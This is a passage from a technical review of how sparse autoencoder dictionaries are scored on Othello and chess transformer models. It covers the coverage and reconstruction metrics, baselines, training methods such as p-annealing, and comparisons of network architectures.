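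In the worked example, the pawn and the knight are each in place in 60% of positions, so an always-on feature would score 0.75 for each. Adding such a feature to the dictionary would raise coverage from 0.80 to 0.84 and replace the accurate features A, B and C as the best match for the pawn and the knight. Board reconstruction would not change, because an always-on feature gets a label only if the property is true in at least 95% of the training positions.

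The floor is much higher for Othello than for chess pieces. Over the first 59 moves of an Othello game, an average of 34 squares are occupied, so the average of the 128 "mine" and "theirs" properties is true in about 27% of positions. That gives an always-on floor of about 0.42, or slightly less in practice, because some squares fill earlier than others and the floor rises more slowly as p increases. A chess board has at most 32 pieces and 768 piece properties, so the average property is true in at most 4% of positions, and the floor is below 0.08. Equal coverage scores on the two games therefore don't mean the dictionaries are equally good.

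Chess strategy properties vary more. The best feature for "White could give check with the next move" had an F1 of 0.54, but a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the network reached 0.52 for the same property. A feature that is always on would also reach 0.52 if a check were available in about 35% of positions. Such a property may have high coverage mostly because it is common.

To correct for this, researchers can publish each property's frequency and always-on score next to its F1, or rescale each F1 by its own floor before averaging, as Garg does for probes. Neither method removes all undeserved credit. A feature that depends only on the move number would beat the always-on floor for any square that tends to fill late, even though it carries no information about who played where.

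### What the average divides by

The cap of 0.667 on Othello coverage comes from the divisor of 192 that Cao and colleagues report, when only 128 properties can score.

Only they report this, but two other numbers fit their account. Their comparison includes dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues released, and its highest coverage score is near 0.5, about the same as the original maximum of 0.52. If the original scores had used a divisor of 128, the same dictionaries should have scored a third lower with a divisor of 192.

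The other number is 0.27, the best Othello coverage from SAEs trained on a network with random weights. An always-on feature, which is uninformative, would score about 0.42 with a divisor of 128 and about 0.28 with a divisor of 192. If the divisor were 128, these SAEs would have done much worse than that single feature. That is possible, since a dictionary need not contain an always-on feature, but a divisor of 192 is the simpler explanation.

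Karvonen and colleagues also list a coverage of 0.99 for linear probes on Othello, which is above the supposed maximum. If Cao and colleagues are right, the probe's average must have left out the empty squares. The published comparison of probes and SAEs would then use two different scales, and the best SAE would score 0.78 on the probe's scale (0.52 × 192/128).

Anyone running the public evaluation code can check which divisor it uses by testing an artificial dictionary with one perfect feature for each of the 128 properties. Coverage should be 1.0, and if it is 0.667, the code divides by 192. The same test is worth running on chess. The published formula divides by all 768 piece properties, but 32 of them put a pawn on a row it can never occupy, and masking the starting squares removes another 32. If the code counts all 64 as zeros, chess coverage can't exceed 704/768, or about 0.92.

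The divisor doesn't affect the board reconstruction score. A masked square counts as neither a piece to find nor a false positive, so it doesn't enter the F1 of a reconstructed board.

### Chance matches among thousands of features

The best of 8,192 features may fit a property partly by luck, especially if the property is rare. For example, a black knight might stand on a certain square in only five of 40,000 chess positions. If every feature fired at five positions chosen at random, the probability that a given feature fired at one of the knight's positions would be about 25 in 40,000. About five of the 8,192 features would do so. Each would have an F1 of 2 × 1 / (5 + 5) = 0.20, while the always-on floor for this property is 0.00025. On new games, these features would score close to zero.

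The problem is worse with real firings because they are not independent. A knight that reaches an unusual square often stays there for several turns, and a feature that responds to something else about that game may fire on all of them.

Board reconstruction uses one set of games to label features and another to compute the score, a separation that the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes. This gives some protection against luck, because a feature that was labeled by luck will make false predictions on the test games and lower the score. The published formula for coverage doesn't separate the games used to pick the best feature from the games used to compute its F1, so luck raises the score.

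To avoid selection bias, the best feature and threshold for each property should be chosen on the training games and their F1 computed on test games that are not in the training set. For common Othello properties the result should hardly change, since 1,000 games provide tens of thousands of positions. The correction matters more for chess, where many combinations of piece and square are rare.

The labelling step can produce chance matches too. A feature that fires at only one training position has a precision of 1 for everything true there, so in Othello it would get a label for every occupied square. Cao and colleagues therefore require at least 10 firings before labelling a feature. Karvonen and colleagues mention no minimum in their definition.

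The table gives the number of false labels to expect for one property if all 8,192 features fired at random, independent positions. A feature that fires fewer than 20 times can reach 95% only if the property holds every time it fires.

| Firings per feature | Property true in 50% of positions | Property true in 25% of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.008 |

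A minimum of 10 firings removes nearly all of these false labels, but only if the firings are independent. If White's bishop sits on c4 for ten turns of a chess game, a feature that fires only on those turns would meet the minimum and get a label for the bishop and for every other scored piece that stayed in place. Requiring firings from several games would be safer than counting positions. A higher minimum also excludes features for configurations that are real but rare.

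### Averaging over boards or pooling the squares

The published formula for board reconstruction computes an F1 for each test position and averages them, so every board has equal weight. Cao and colleagues say the suite instead adds up the correct predictions, false alarms and misses over all squares of all positions, and computes one F1 from the totals. This gives more weight to boards with more pieces.

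In the worked example at t = 0, the average over boards is 0.90. The labelled features identify 18 of the 19 pieces with no false alarms, so the pooled score is 2 × 18 / (18 + 19) = 0.97. The pooled score is higher here because the failed board contained only one of the four pieces.

Pooling can also give a lower score than averaging. Suppose a dictionary finds all 5 discs on an early Othello board but only 25 of the 50 discs on a late one, with no false alarms. The two boards have F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.67, which average 0.83. Pooled, the dictionary has found 30 of 55 discs, and its F1 is 2 × 30 / (30 + 55) = 0.71. Nanda and colleagues found that even probes read the Othello board less accurately towards the end of the game. Because late boards have more discs, pooling gives the most weight to positions where the network's representation of the board is least reliable.

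In chess, averaging F1 over boards is a problem when a board has few or no pieces to find. At the period in "1.", before White's opening move, every piece is on its starting square, so masking those squares leaves nothing to find. If the dictionary also predicts nothing, the F1 is 0/0, and the researcher has to decide whether to score the board as 1, score it as 0 or exclude it. The next period, after one move by each side, usually has just two pieces to find, so a single miss can cut that board's F1 by a third. Such positions occur in every game, and under equal weighting they count as much as a middlegame with twenty displaced pieces. Pooling avoids both problems, because a board with nothing to find adds nothing to the totals unless the dictionary produces a false positive.

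## Reading a dictionary's score against baselines

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each game's network and published the best coverage and the best board reconstruction. For comparison, they scored SAEs trained on copies of the networks with random weights, and linear probes trained on the original networks.

| | SAE, random weights | SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
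| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Whether 0.52 is a mediocre score and 0.95 an excellent one depends on what an uninformative dictionary would score and on the highest possible score.

### What each comparison isolates

The gap between the two SAE columns shows the effect of training the game network. Whether the network is trained or not, its SAE can pick up the move number and has thousands of features, some of which will match a property by chance. In chess, the SAE on the untrained network gets a reconstruction score of only 0.01, so nearly all of the trained network's 0.85 depends on something the network learned.

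Metrics that use no labels can miss this difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. Board reconstruction scores differ clearly between the two, because an untrained network has not learned to represent where the pieces are. But a random-weight baseline can be too easy to beat, as Garg's placement floor showed for probes.

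The random-weight baseline also doesn't show whether the SAE was needed. Karvonen tested this after submitting the paper, by scoring the MLP neurons of layer 6 as if each were a dictionary feature. In his blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, he reports that the Othello neurons did surprisingly well on coverage. They also did well on reconstruction, although SAEs did better. An Othello dictionary's score is therefore partly due to the network's own neurons, which already separate parts of the board.

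Comparing the SAE's score with the probe's shows how much information the SAE misses that a linear classifier can read from the same activations. In Othello, the SAE's F1 of 0.95 allows about five times as many errors per correctly identified disc as the probe's 0.99. In chess, where the scores are 0.85 and 0.98, the SAE's allows about nine times as many. Karvonen and colleagues take the gap as a sign that SAEs don't capture all the information in the network. Part of the gap may instead come from the scoring rule, which reduces each feature to on or off and ignores any feature below 95% precision.

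Within each game, the probe has the same score for coverage as for reconstruction, and the paper's more detailed chess table lists only one F1 for the probe. Karvonen and colleagues probably computed one F1 for the whole board and reported it as both scores. If so, the probe's 0.99 is not an average over properties, so it is only a rough target for coverage.

The difference between coverage and reconstruction shows how far the dictionary describes pieces in combination. In Karvonen's post on chess, for example, when feature 172 is active, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. When its activation is above half its maximum, the chance of the bishop rises to 98%, so at that threshold the feature gets a label for both pieces. One reader of the post suggested that the feature tracks a particular opening. Like the features for pairs of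 pieces in the worked example, it helps reconstruction more than coverage. Karvonen leaves open what the best possible coverage is, since a dictionary that described the network faithfully might score well below 1.

### The Othello scores on a full scale

The divisor that Cao and colleagues report may also lower the maximum possible Othello coverage. If the published values are subject to the resulting cap of 0.667, multiplying them by 1.5 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares both the published and the rescaled values with the always-on feature.

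| | As published | Rescaled, if the cap applies |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Always-on feature | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Trained SAE's share of the range from always-on to perfect | 17% | 62% |

The always-on score in the first column assumes that the published figures have no cap. The rescaled values and the shares are calculations, not published measurements.

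Without the cap, the best of more than 500 SAEs barely beats an always-on feature, which carries no information, whereas with the cap the trained SAE covers well over half of the range above that feature's score. The capped result is more plausible because it puts the random-weight SAE level with the always-on feature, but it depends on Cao and colleagues' account of the code.

In chess, the always-on score is below 0.08 and the cap is at least 0.92, so the published coverage of 0.48 needs little correction. The random-weight SAE scores 0.11, slightly above the always-on score, perhaps because some features track the move number.

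The cap doesn't affect reconstruction, and an always-on feature gets no label there, so the Othello score of 0.95 needs no adjustment. It also has some independent support from Cao and colleagues, who scored eight dictionaries, five of them released by Karvonen and colleagues, and got a best score of 0.938.

### Chess properties one at a time

An average can hide very different results, so Karvonen and colleagues also scored the chess properties separately, for the trained network and for an untrained copy. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the trained SAE's gain in coverage over the untrained SAE as a share of the gap between the untrained SAE and the trained network's probe.

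| Property | Probe | Coverage | Reconstruction | Untrained coverage | Untrained reconstruction | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 100% |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 93% |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 68% |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 51% |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 49% |
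| May castle on the queen's side | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 47% |
| May castle on the king's side | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 43% |
| Legal destination squares | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 38% |
| Pieces on squares | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 34% |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 31% |
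| Has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 26% |
| Two like pieces can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 25% |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 19% |
| Could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 5% |

**Check and en passant.** The SAE recovers both properties almost as well as the probe does, but the perfect score for check is not very impressive, because PGN marks every check with a "+". A text search for that character after Black's last move would also detect check, without using the network. The blog post *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when the "+" is missing from a transcript in which White is in check, almost none of the good check features activate, and the network has nearly a 40% chance of predicting an illegal move that leaves the king in check. The features therefore seem to detect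 the "+" rather than an attack on the king. The network does use them, since raising their activations makes it much more likely to move the king.

The random-weight baseline doesn't reveal this shortcut. The untrained SAE scores only 0.13 for check, presumably because an untrained network doesn't separate the latest "+" from the rest of the transcript. When the notation might indicate a property directly, a researcher also needs a baseline computed from the text.

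The 0.90 for en passant is better evidence of a feature that depends on the board. PGN doesn't mark when such a capture is available, so the network has to compute that Black's pawn has just advanced two squares and that a white pawn stands beside it. The opportunity is also rare, so an always-on feature would score close to zero.

**Forks and pins.** The probe's F1 is only 0.68 for forks and 0.67 for pins. For each property, it falls short of a perfect score by about half as much as the SAE does, so the SAE's low scores are only partly due to the SAE itself. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Chess-GPT doesn't represent these properties linearly and may not represent them at all. But the SAE's coverage is far below the probe's, so it still misses much of what the probe can read.

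One of the paper's examples may help explain the low score for pins. This feature responds when a move can end a diagonal check by creating a pin, whichever piece is involved. Such a feature can be very precise and still miss most pins. If the labelled features keep a precision of about 95% on the test games, a reconstruction score of 0.20 means they together detect only about 11% of pins.

The probe scores for hard properties may also be too low. On the untrained network, the probe's F1 for "could give check" is 0.19, while the best SAE feature reaches 0.52. A single feature of a standard SAE is itself a linear classifier, so the best linear probe should do at least as well. The probe's threshold probably causes the gap. A probe trained by logistic regression normally predicts "yes" only when it assigns the property a probability above 50%, which rarely happens when the property is uncommon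 and the activations carry little information about it. Coverage instead uses the threshold that gives the best score. Choosing the probe's threshold for F1 too would make the comparison fair, and might raise the scores for forks and pins on the trained network.

**Checks available and ambiguous moves.** Training the network raises coverage of "could give check" only from 0.52 to 0.54. Coverage of ambiguous moves, where two pieces of the same type can reach one square, rises from 0.52 to 0.57. These scores may mostly reflect how common the properties are. The result for available checks shows a weakness in the dictionaries, because the probe detects that property with an F1 of 0.93.

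Reconstruction scores show that the trained SAEs did learn something about both properties. The score rises from 0.03 to 0.27 for available checks and from 0.00 to 0.25 for ambiguous moves, because features that are on most of the time no longer get credit.

An untrained network can also score well when a property follows from the move number or the notation. Most players still have their queen early in the game, so a feature that marks early positions detects queens well. The untrained SAE's coverage for the queen is 0.93, against 0.96 for the trained one. Both scores are so close to the probe's that rounding alone could substantially raise or lower the 43% in the table.

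Castling appears in the transcript as "O-O" or "O-O-O", and a player who has castled can't do so again. This helps the untrained SAE reach a reconstruction score of 0.75 for the right to castle. The trained SAE scores much higher, at 0.98, so the property isn't just an artefact of notation.

These high baselines also raise the average for the whole strategy list. If its 140 properties are weighted equally, the figures in the table give an average coverage of about 0.67 for the trained network and 0.52 for the untrained one. For pieces on squares, coverage is 0.41 for the trained network and 0.11 for the untrained one. The SAEs therefore score higher on strategy than on piece positions, but training the network adds only half as much to the strategy score.

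### Two sets of scores for the chess board

The main table gives the trained chess SAE 0.48 for coverage of piece positions and 0.85 for reconstruction. The table that breaks results down by property gives 0.41 and 0.67. Both tables are supposed to show the best SAE on the residual stream after the sixth layer, so the scores should match.

Neither the paper nor Karvonen and colleagues' conference slides explain the difference, and Karvonen's post repeats the 0.85. The scores for the probe and the untrained network are the same in both tables. A change in the scoring method would probably have altered some of those too, so the tables may use different sets of trained SAEs, but this is a guess.

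Both pairs of scores are far above the random-weight baseline. The difference between them matters more when comparing a new dictionary with the published result, because a reconstruction score of 0.75 would beat one figure and fall short of the other. The safest course is to rescore the released SAEs with the code used to score the new dictionary.

### The order in which to read a score

It is best to start with the scale and then compare the score with stronger baselines. One example is the property "has both bishops", which has a coverage of 0.86.

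1. **Cap.** Find the highest score that the calculation allows. For a single property that is sometimes true, it is 1. For an average, it depends on the divisor.
2. **Always-on floor.** Find how often the property is true. The published tables omit these frequencies, but if White has both bishops in 68% of positions, an always-on feature scores 0.81.
3. **Untrained network.** Subtract what an SAE gets without any learning by the game network. Here that is also 0.81, which leaves a gain of 0.05. If the notation could reveal the property, score a text search as well.
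4. **Probe.** Compare the gain with what a linear classifier can read from the trained network. The probe scores 1.00, so the SAE has gained 0.05 out of a possible 0.19.

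## Comparing dictionary training methods on board games

Baselines help to judge a single dictionary, but researchers more often want to know which of several training methods produces better dictionaries. For that, the absolute score matters less than whether the methods were tested under equal conditions. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the board metrics to make such comparisons and tested four methods on both Othello and chess. Later studies have compared newer kinds of SAE and whole networks, but usually on one game and often under unequal conditions.

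### Making the comparison fair

Sparsity is the main thing to control when comparing SAEs. Any SAE can reconstruct activations more accurately if more of its features are active, and its board scores also change with L0, the average number of active features. At default settings, the eight kinds of SAE that Cao and colleagues compared had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so comparing one dictionary of each kind would mostly have measured differences in sparsity.

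The remedy is to train each method at many sparsity settings and compare scores at the same L0. Suppose method A has a coverage of 0.42 at an L0 of 50 and 0.48 at an L0 of 100, while method B has 0.45 at an L0 of 70. A's best score is higher, but 70 is about halfway between 50 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, so A would score about 0.45 there, the same as B.

The methods should also use the same layer, training games, number of training tokens and dictionary size. Each should get a similar amount of tuning and be run several times with different random seeds.

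The blog post *Research Report: Alternative Sparsity Methods for Sparse Autoencoders* is an early comparison on Othello. It counts the properties of individual squares that at least one SAE feature detects with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) An SAE with the usual L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the activations, detected 29 properties, and one with no sparsity penalty detected only one. A "top-k" SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations, detected 34. A "leaky" version, which shrinks the other activations to a small value instead of removing them, detected 45.

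These dictionaries were not matched on sparsity, and the post measures sparsity inconsistently, giving the share of activations above 1.0 for one method and above 0.01 for another. A strict L0 would count the small values that a leaky top-k SAE lets through, so even matching on L0 requires agreement on what counts as active. The author tuned each method by educated guesses and regards the results as a way to find methods worth studying, not as strong evidence against L1.

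The L1 result came from reproducing an earlier experiment, which had found 33 good detectors with the same penalty coefficient. These two attempts at the same method differed by four detectors, so the top-k SAE's lead of five is hard to interpret.

### How p-annealing works

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs per game, each on 300 million tokens. They used two architectures, standard and Gated, each with and without a new technique called *p-annealing*. Both the Gated architecture and p-annealing address *shrinkage*, a side effect of the L1 penalty. The penalty is meant to reduce the number of active features, but it also grows with the size of each activation, so training pushes activations below the values that would reconstruct the input best.

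A Gated SAE separates the decision to activate a feature from the choice of its size:

f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

The first factor is 1 or 0 for each feature, and the second sets the magnitude. The sparsity penalty applies only to the positive gate values, so it doesn't directly shrink the magnitudes. An extra loss term trains the gate values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. A Gated SAE needs 50% more computation per forward pass than a standard one.

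With p-annealing, the architecture stays the same and the penalty changes during training. The penalty on an activation vector is

λ × Σ_i f_i(x)^p

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it approaches a count of the active features. At p = 1, one feature with an activation of 4 gets the same penalty as four features with an activation of 1 each. At p = 0.2, the penalty for the single feature is only 4^0.2 = 1.32, while the total for the four is still 4, so the penalty pushes training much more strongly toward using one feature.

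A low p also reduces shrinkage. The penalty pushes an activation f towards zero with a strength equal to its slope, λ × p × f^(p−1). At p = 1 this slope is λ for every active feature. At p = 0.2 it is about 1.26λ for an activation of 0.1 but only 0.06λ for an activation of 5, so the penalty still shrinks weak activations but leaves strong ones almost unchanged.

Starting with a low p would be simpler, but the penalty is then non-convex, and in early experiments training tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore lower p gradually:

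1. Keep p at 1 for the first 10,000 training steps.
2. Lower p by an equal amount at every later step, so that it reaches 0.2 at the end. With batches of 8,192 tokens there are about 36,600 steps in total, so the decline takes about 26,600.
3. Each time p changes, rescale the coefficient so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same:

λ_new = λ_old × (Σ f^p_old) / (Σ f^p_new)

The sums run over all features and the most recent batches. The rescaling matters because lowering p changes the size of the penalty even if the activations stay the same. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 at p = 1 and 0.63 at p = 0.2, so the penalty on a dictionary with many weak activations would grow unless λ fell. When Karvonen and colleagues kept λ constant, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a fixed p.

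The same change works for a Gated SAE if the penalty uses the gate values instead of the activations. The best λ is then different, so each combination needs its own λ sweep.

### What the 2024 comparison found

Standard SAEs with p-annealing consistently beat those with a constant L1 penalty, both on coverage and on the older measures, L0 and loss recovered. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs trained without p-annealing, and they required less computation.

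Karvonen and colleagues are less consistent about how Gated SAEs and p-annealed standard SAEs compare on other scores. They write in one passage that Gated SAEs recover more of the chess network's loss, but in another that the two methods are very similar on the older measures and p-annealing is clearly better on the board metrics. The safest reading is that p-annealing brings a standard SAE about level with a Gated one on coverage.

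They also measured shrinkage directly, by finding the number γ by which to divide an SAE's output to best fit the original activation. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1. Both p-annealing and the Gated architecture moved γ closer to 1. Shrinkage was much smaller in chess, where γ was around 0.98, than in Othello, where it was around 0.80. A method that corrects shrinkage therefore has more to correct in Othello, which is one reason to test methods on both games.

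The board metrics are most clearly useful for comparing dictionary sizes. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered. Karvonen and colleagues expected the larger SAEs to be better because they have greater capacity, and the larger ones did score higher on coverage and board reconstruction in both games.

Some of this advantage may come simply from having more features. Adding features to a dictionary can never lower its coverage, and 8,192 features have twice as many opportunities for a chance match as 4,096. Scoring random halves of the larger dictionary would help test this. If a random half did about as well as a dictionary trained with 4,096 features, the gain would come mainly from having more candidates. The improvement in board reconstruction is better evidence, because extra features can lower that score by adding false pieces to the board.

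In both games, the best board scores were at the "elbow" of the curve that plots loss recovered against L0. Loss recovered rises steeply as the first features become available, then levels off at the elbow, where an SAE already preserves most of the network's performance. Karvonen and colleagues also found the features there easiest to interpret by hand. Researchers already favoured this region by rule of thumb, and the board scores provided quantitative evidence for that choice.

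This makes it risky to compare methods at only one L0. If two methods have their elbows at different points, which one scores better can depend on the L0 chosen.

### A newer SAE that makes no difference on chess

Matryoshka SAEs are a good test of whether the board metrics can detect an improvement. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest uses only the first features, each larger one adds more, and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This is meant to make early features keep their general meanings instead of leaving gaps that more specific features fill.

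*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares Matryoshka SAEs with standard, p-annealed, Gated and TopK SAEs on Karvonen's chess network. Up to an L0 of about 150, there was no significant difference in coverage or board reconstruction, and most methods scored best in that range. At higher L0, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse.

The researchers suggest that the chess network's small size explains this result. Its activations have 512 dimensions, so 150 active features equal 29% of the number of dimensions, a much larger proportion than in Gemma-2-2B, the language model they used for their main experiments. They did find a difference between the methods in Gemma-2-2B. To measure how much the features had in common, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's features. For the largest dictionaries, this second SAE explained 55% of the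 variance for BatchTopK, the conventional method they used for comparison, and 42% for Matryoshka.

A tie on chess is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good elsewhere. The tie is still somewhat surprising, because one might expect the Matryoshka design to improve coverage. If a feature for "knight on f3" stopped firing whenever a feature for a common opening position fired, its recall would fall, and nested dictionaries should prevent such gaps. Either these gaps aren't a major cause of low coverage in chess, or the metric is too coarse to show the improvement.

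### Eight kinds of SAE at similar sparsity

The most careful attempt to match sparsity is by Cao and colleagues, who compared eight kinds of SAE on Othello. Five came from the dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues had released: standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing, and TopK. Cao and colleagues trained the other three themselves:

- **BatchTopK** keeps a fixed number of activations per batch, so that some inputs can use more features than others.
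- **SpaDE** scores each feature by the distance between the input and a learned prototype, and forces the activations to sum to 1.
- **Cosine SpaDE**, a new variant, uses the angle to the prototype in place of the distance.

All the dictionaries had 8,192 features. To choose a common sparsity, the researchers first picked the best configuration of each kind, using an equally weighted average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. The average L0 of these eight configurations was 219. For each kind, they then took the available dictionary with the L0 closest to 219 on a logarithmic scale. The L0s of the eight chosen dictionaries ranged from 184 to 260.

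Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 even among these dictionaries of similar sparsity, so sparsity (L0) alone indicates little about whether a dictionary's features correspond to the board.

An L0 of 219 is rather high for a board with an average of 34 discs. Half of the score used to nominate configurations measures how faithfully the SAE reconstructs the activations, which usually improves with more active features, so the procedure may have favoured dense dictionaries. Cosine SpaDE favoured a lower L0, since no setting gave it one much above 183. The ranking could be different at a target L0 of 60 or 100.

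### Detecting illegal moves without labels

Cao and colleagues wanted these dictionaries for a practical task, detecting illegal moves from the network's activations without training on labelled examples. Their detector uses the distance between the activations at successive moves:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖₂

Here z_t is either the raw activation at move t or the vector of SAE feature activations. Typical distances change over the course of a game, so the researchers standardise each one with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t for the same move number in legal games:

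g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t

The minus sign means that an unusually short step gets a high value. The final score compares the four steps starting at move t with the four before it:

S_t = √2 × (average of g_t to g_(t+3) − average of g_(t−4) to g_(t−1))

If g averages 0.1 before the move and 0.9 from the move onwards, the score is 1.41 × 0.8 = 1.13. This exceeds 0.618, the threshold that best balanced missed violations against false alarms on raw activations, so the detector would flag the move, but only after three more moves have been played.

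The researchers took 500 games and replaced one move in each, between moves 10 and 34, with an illegal one, leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. As a control, they replaced the same move with a different legal one, so that in both versions the later moves came from a game in which the original move had been played. Comparing two legal replacements with each other gave an AUROC close to 0.5, as expected.

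| Scores compared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw activations, any illegal move | 0.68 |
| Raw activations, disc placed on an occupied square | about 0.60 |
| Raw activations, disc placed on an empty square without trapping anything | about 0.76 |
| Gated SAE features, any illegal move | about 0.75 |

Several SAEs improved on the raw activations. The Gated SAE did best, but even it was far from a reliable detector of illegal moves. With raw activations, the best threshold flagged 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. A linear probe trained on labelled moves had an AUROC of 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the step length captures.

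The researchers also tried replacing step length with the length of the activation vector or the angle between successive steps. Step length did best in eight of the nine sets of activations (one raw and eight from SAEs), even though the researchers treated either high or low values of each alternative as suspicious, whichever worked better.

Cao and colleagues don't show that a dictionary's board score predicts how well it detects illegal moves, because they plot the two kinds of score in separate charts and don't calculate whether the rankings agree. With only eight dictionaries, a rank correlation between the two scores would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

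The board metrics and step length may disagree somewhat. The board metrics reduce each feature to on or off and ignore features that match no property on the list. Step length depends on how strongly every feature is active, including features for the stage of the game or the last move. A dictionary could therefore recover the board perfectly while its distances are only weakly related to legality.

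The eight dictionaries also received their inputs in two forms. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on the raw residual stream, while Cao and colleagues first subtracted the average activation and rescaled the result. Each SAE received the form it had been trained on. Cao and colleagues caution that the features are therefore not on one scale, and that they are comparing architectures at similar L0, not measuring one quantity eight ways. The detector standardises distances separately for each SAE, so a uniform change of scale wouldn't affect it, but the form of the input could affect which features an SAE learns. Comparisons among the five older dictionaries, including the Gated one, are therefore cleaner than comparisons between the older and newer groups.

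Cao and colleagues describe the link between short steps and illegal moves as a correlation, and the detector can't identify which rule a move breaks.

Steering would be another practical test for dictionaries with different board scores. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), Jiao, Eilender and colleagues studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They selected positions where the network blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. Amplifying SAE features related to the threat or tactic in the position raised the network's accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%. Researchers could repeat this with several dictionaries to check whether those with better board scores also work better for steering.

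### Comparing whole networks

Yang and colleagues used the board metrics to compare network architectures, scoring the neurons in the sixth layer's MLP instead of SAE features. Their own design, MoE-X, is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer has eight separate MLPs, called experts, and a router selects two of them for each token. MoE-X differs from the usual design in that its experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero, and its router favors the experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons.

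They trained all the networks on the 16 million Lichess games.

| Network | Type | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | mixture of experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Switch | mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 style (GELU) | ordinary | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | mixture of many small experts | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| ReLU | ordinary, different activation function | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet-HD | mixture of many small experts | 0.312 | 0.528 |
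| SoLU | ordinary, different activation function | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet-VD | mixture of many small experts | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| GEGLU | ordinary, different activation function | 0.255 | 0.394 |

All nine models predict moves about equally well, with validation losses between 0.209 and 0.216. SoLU and Monet were designed to make neurons easier to interpret, yet both had low scores, below that of the ordinary GPT-2 design.

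Yang and colleagues matched the networks on the number of parameters active for each token. This is a sensible way to equalise computing cost, but it leaves some networks with more candidate neurons for coverage. The ordinary networks have 4,096 neurons in the layer, while MoE-X and Switch activate the same number at a time but have 16,384 in total, four times as many. The networks also aren't matched on L0, the average number of non-zero neurons. Replacing ReLU with GELU in MoE-X raised L0 from about 166 to about 4,091.

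Their tests of the two design changes are more informative because these networks are the same size. Making both changes raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.840. ReLU experts alone raised it to 0.829 and the new router alone to 0.740, so most of the gain comes from the activation function. Coverage, the other metric, barely changed, staying between 0.404 and 0.428.

Training history matters too. Yang and colleagues found that coverage kept rising after the network's validation loss had levelled off. They started MoE-X from the weights of an already trained ordinary network, and then ran three controls:

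| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary network, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from random weights | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from a trained network | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The final MoE-X is most fairly compared with the ordinary network trained for longer, which reduces MoE-X's lead in reconstruction from 0.23 to 0.17. When trained from random weights, MoE-X has slightly worse reconstruction than that network. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each expert receiving only a fraction of the training tokens.

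They also report that an ordinary network with 8,192 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 features on a narrower network, at a similar total number of parameters. However, the wider network had twice as many neurons per layer as the SAE had features, and Karvonen and colleagues had already found that doubling an SAE's dictionary size improves its coverage. Showing that the neurons are better would require comparing them with an SAE that has 8,192 features.

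### Whether the rankings are stable

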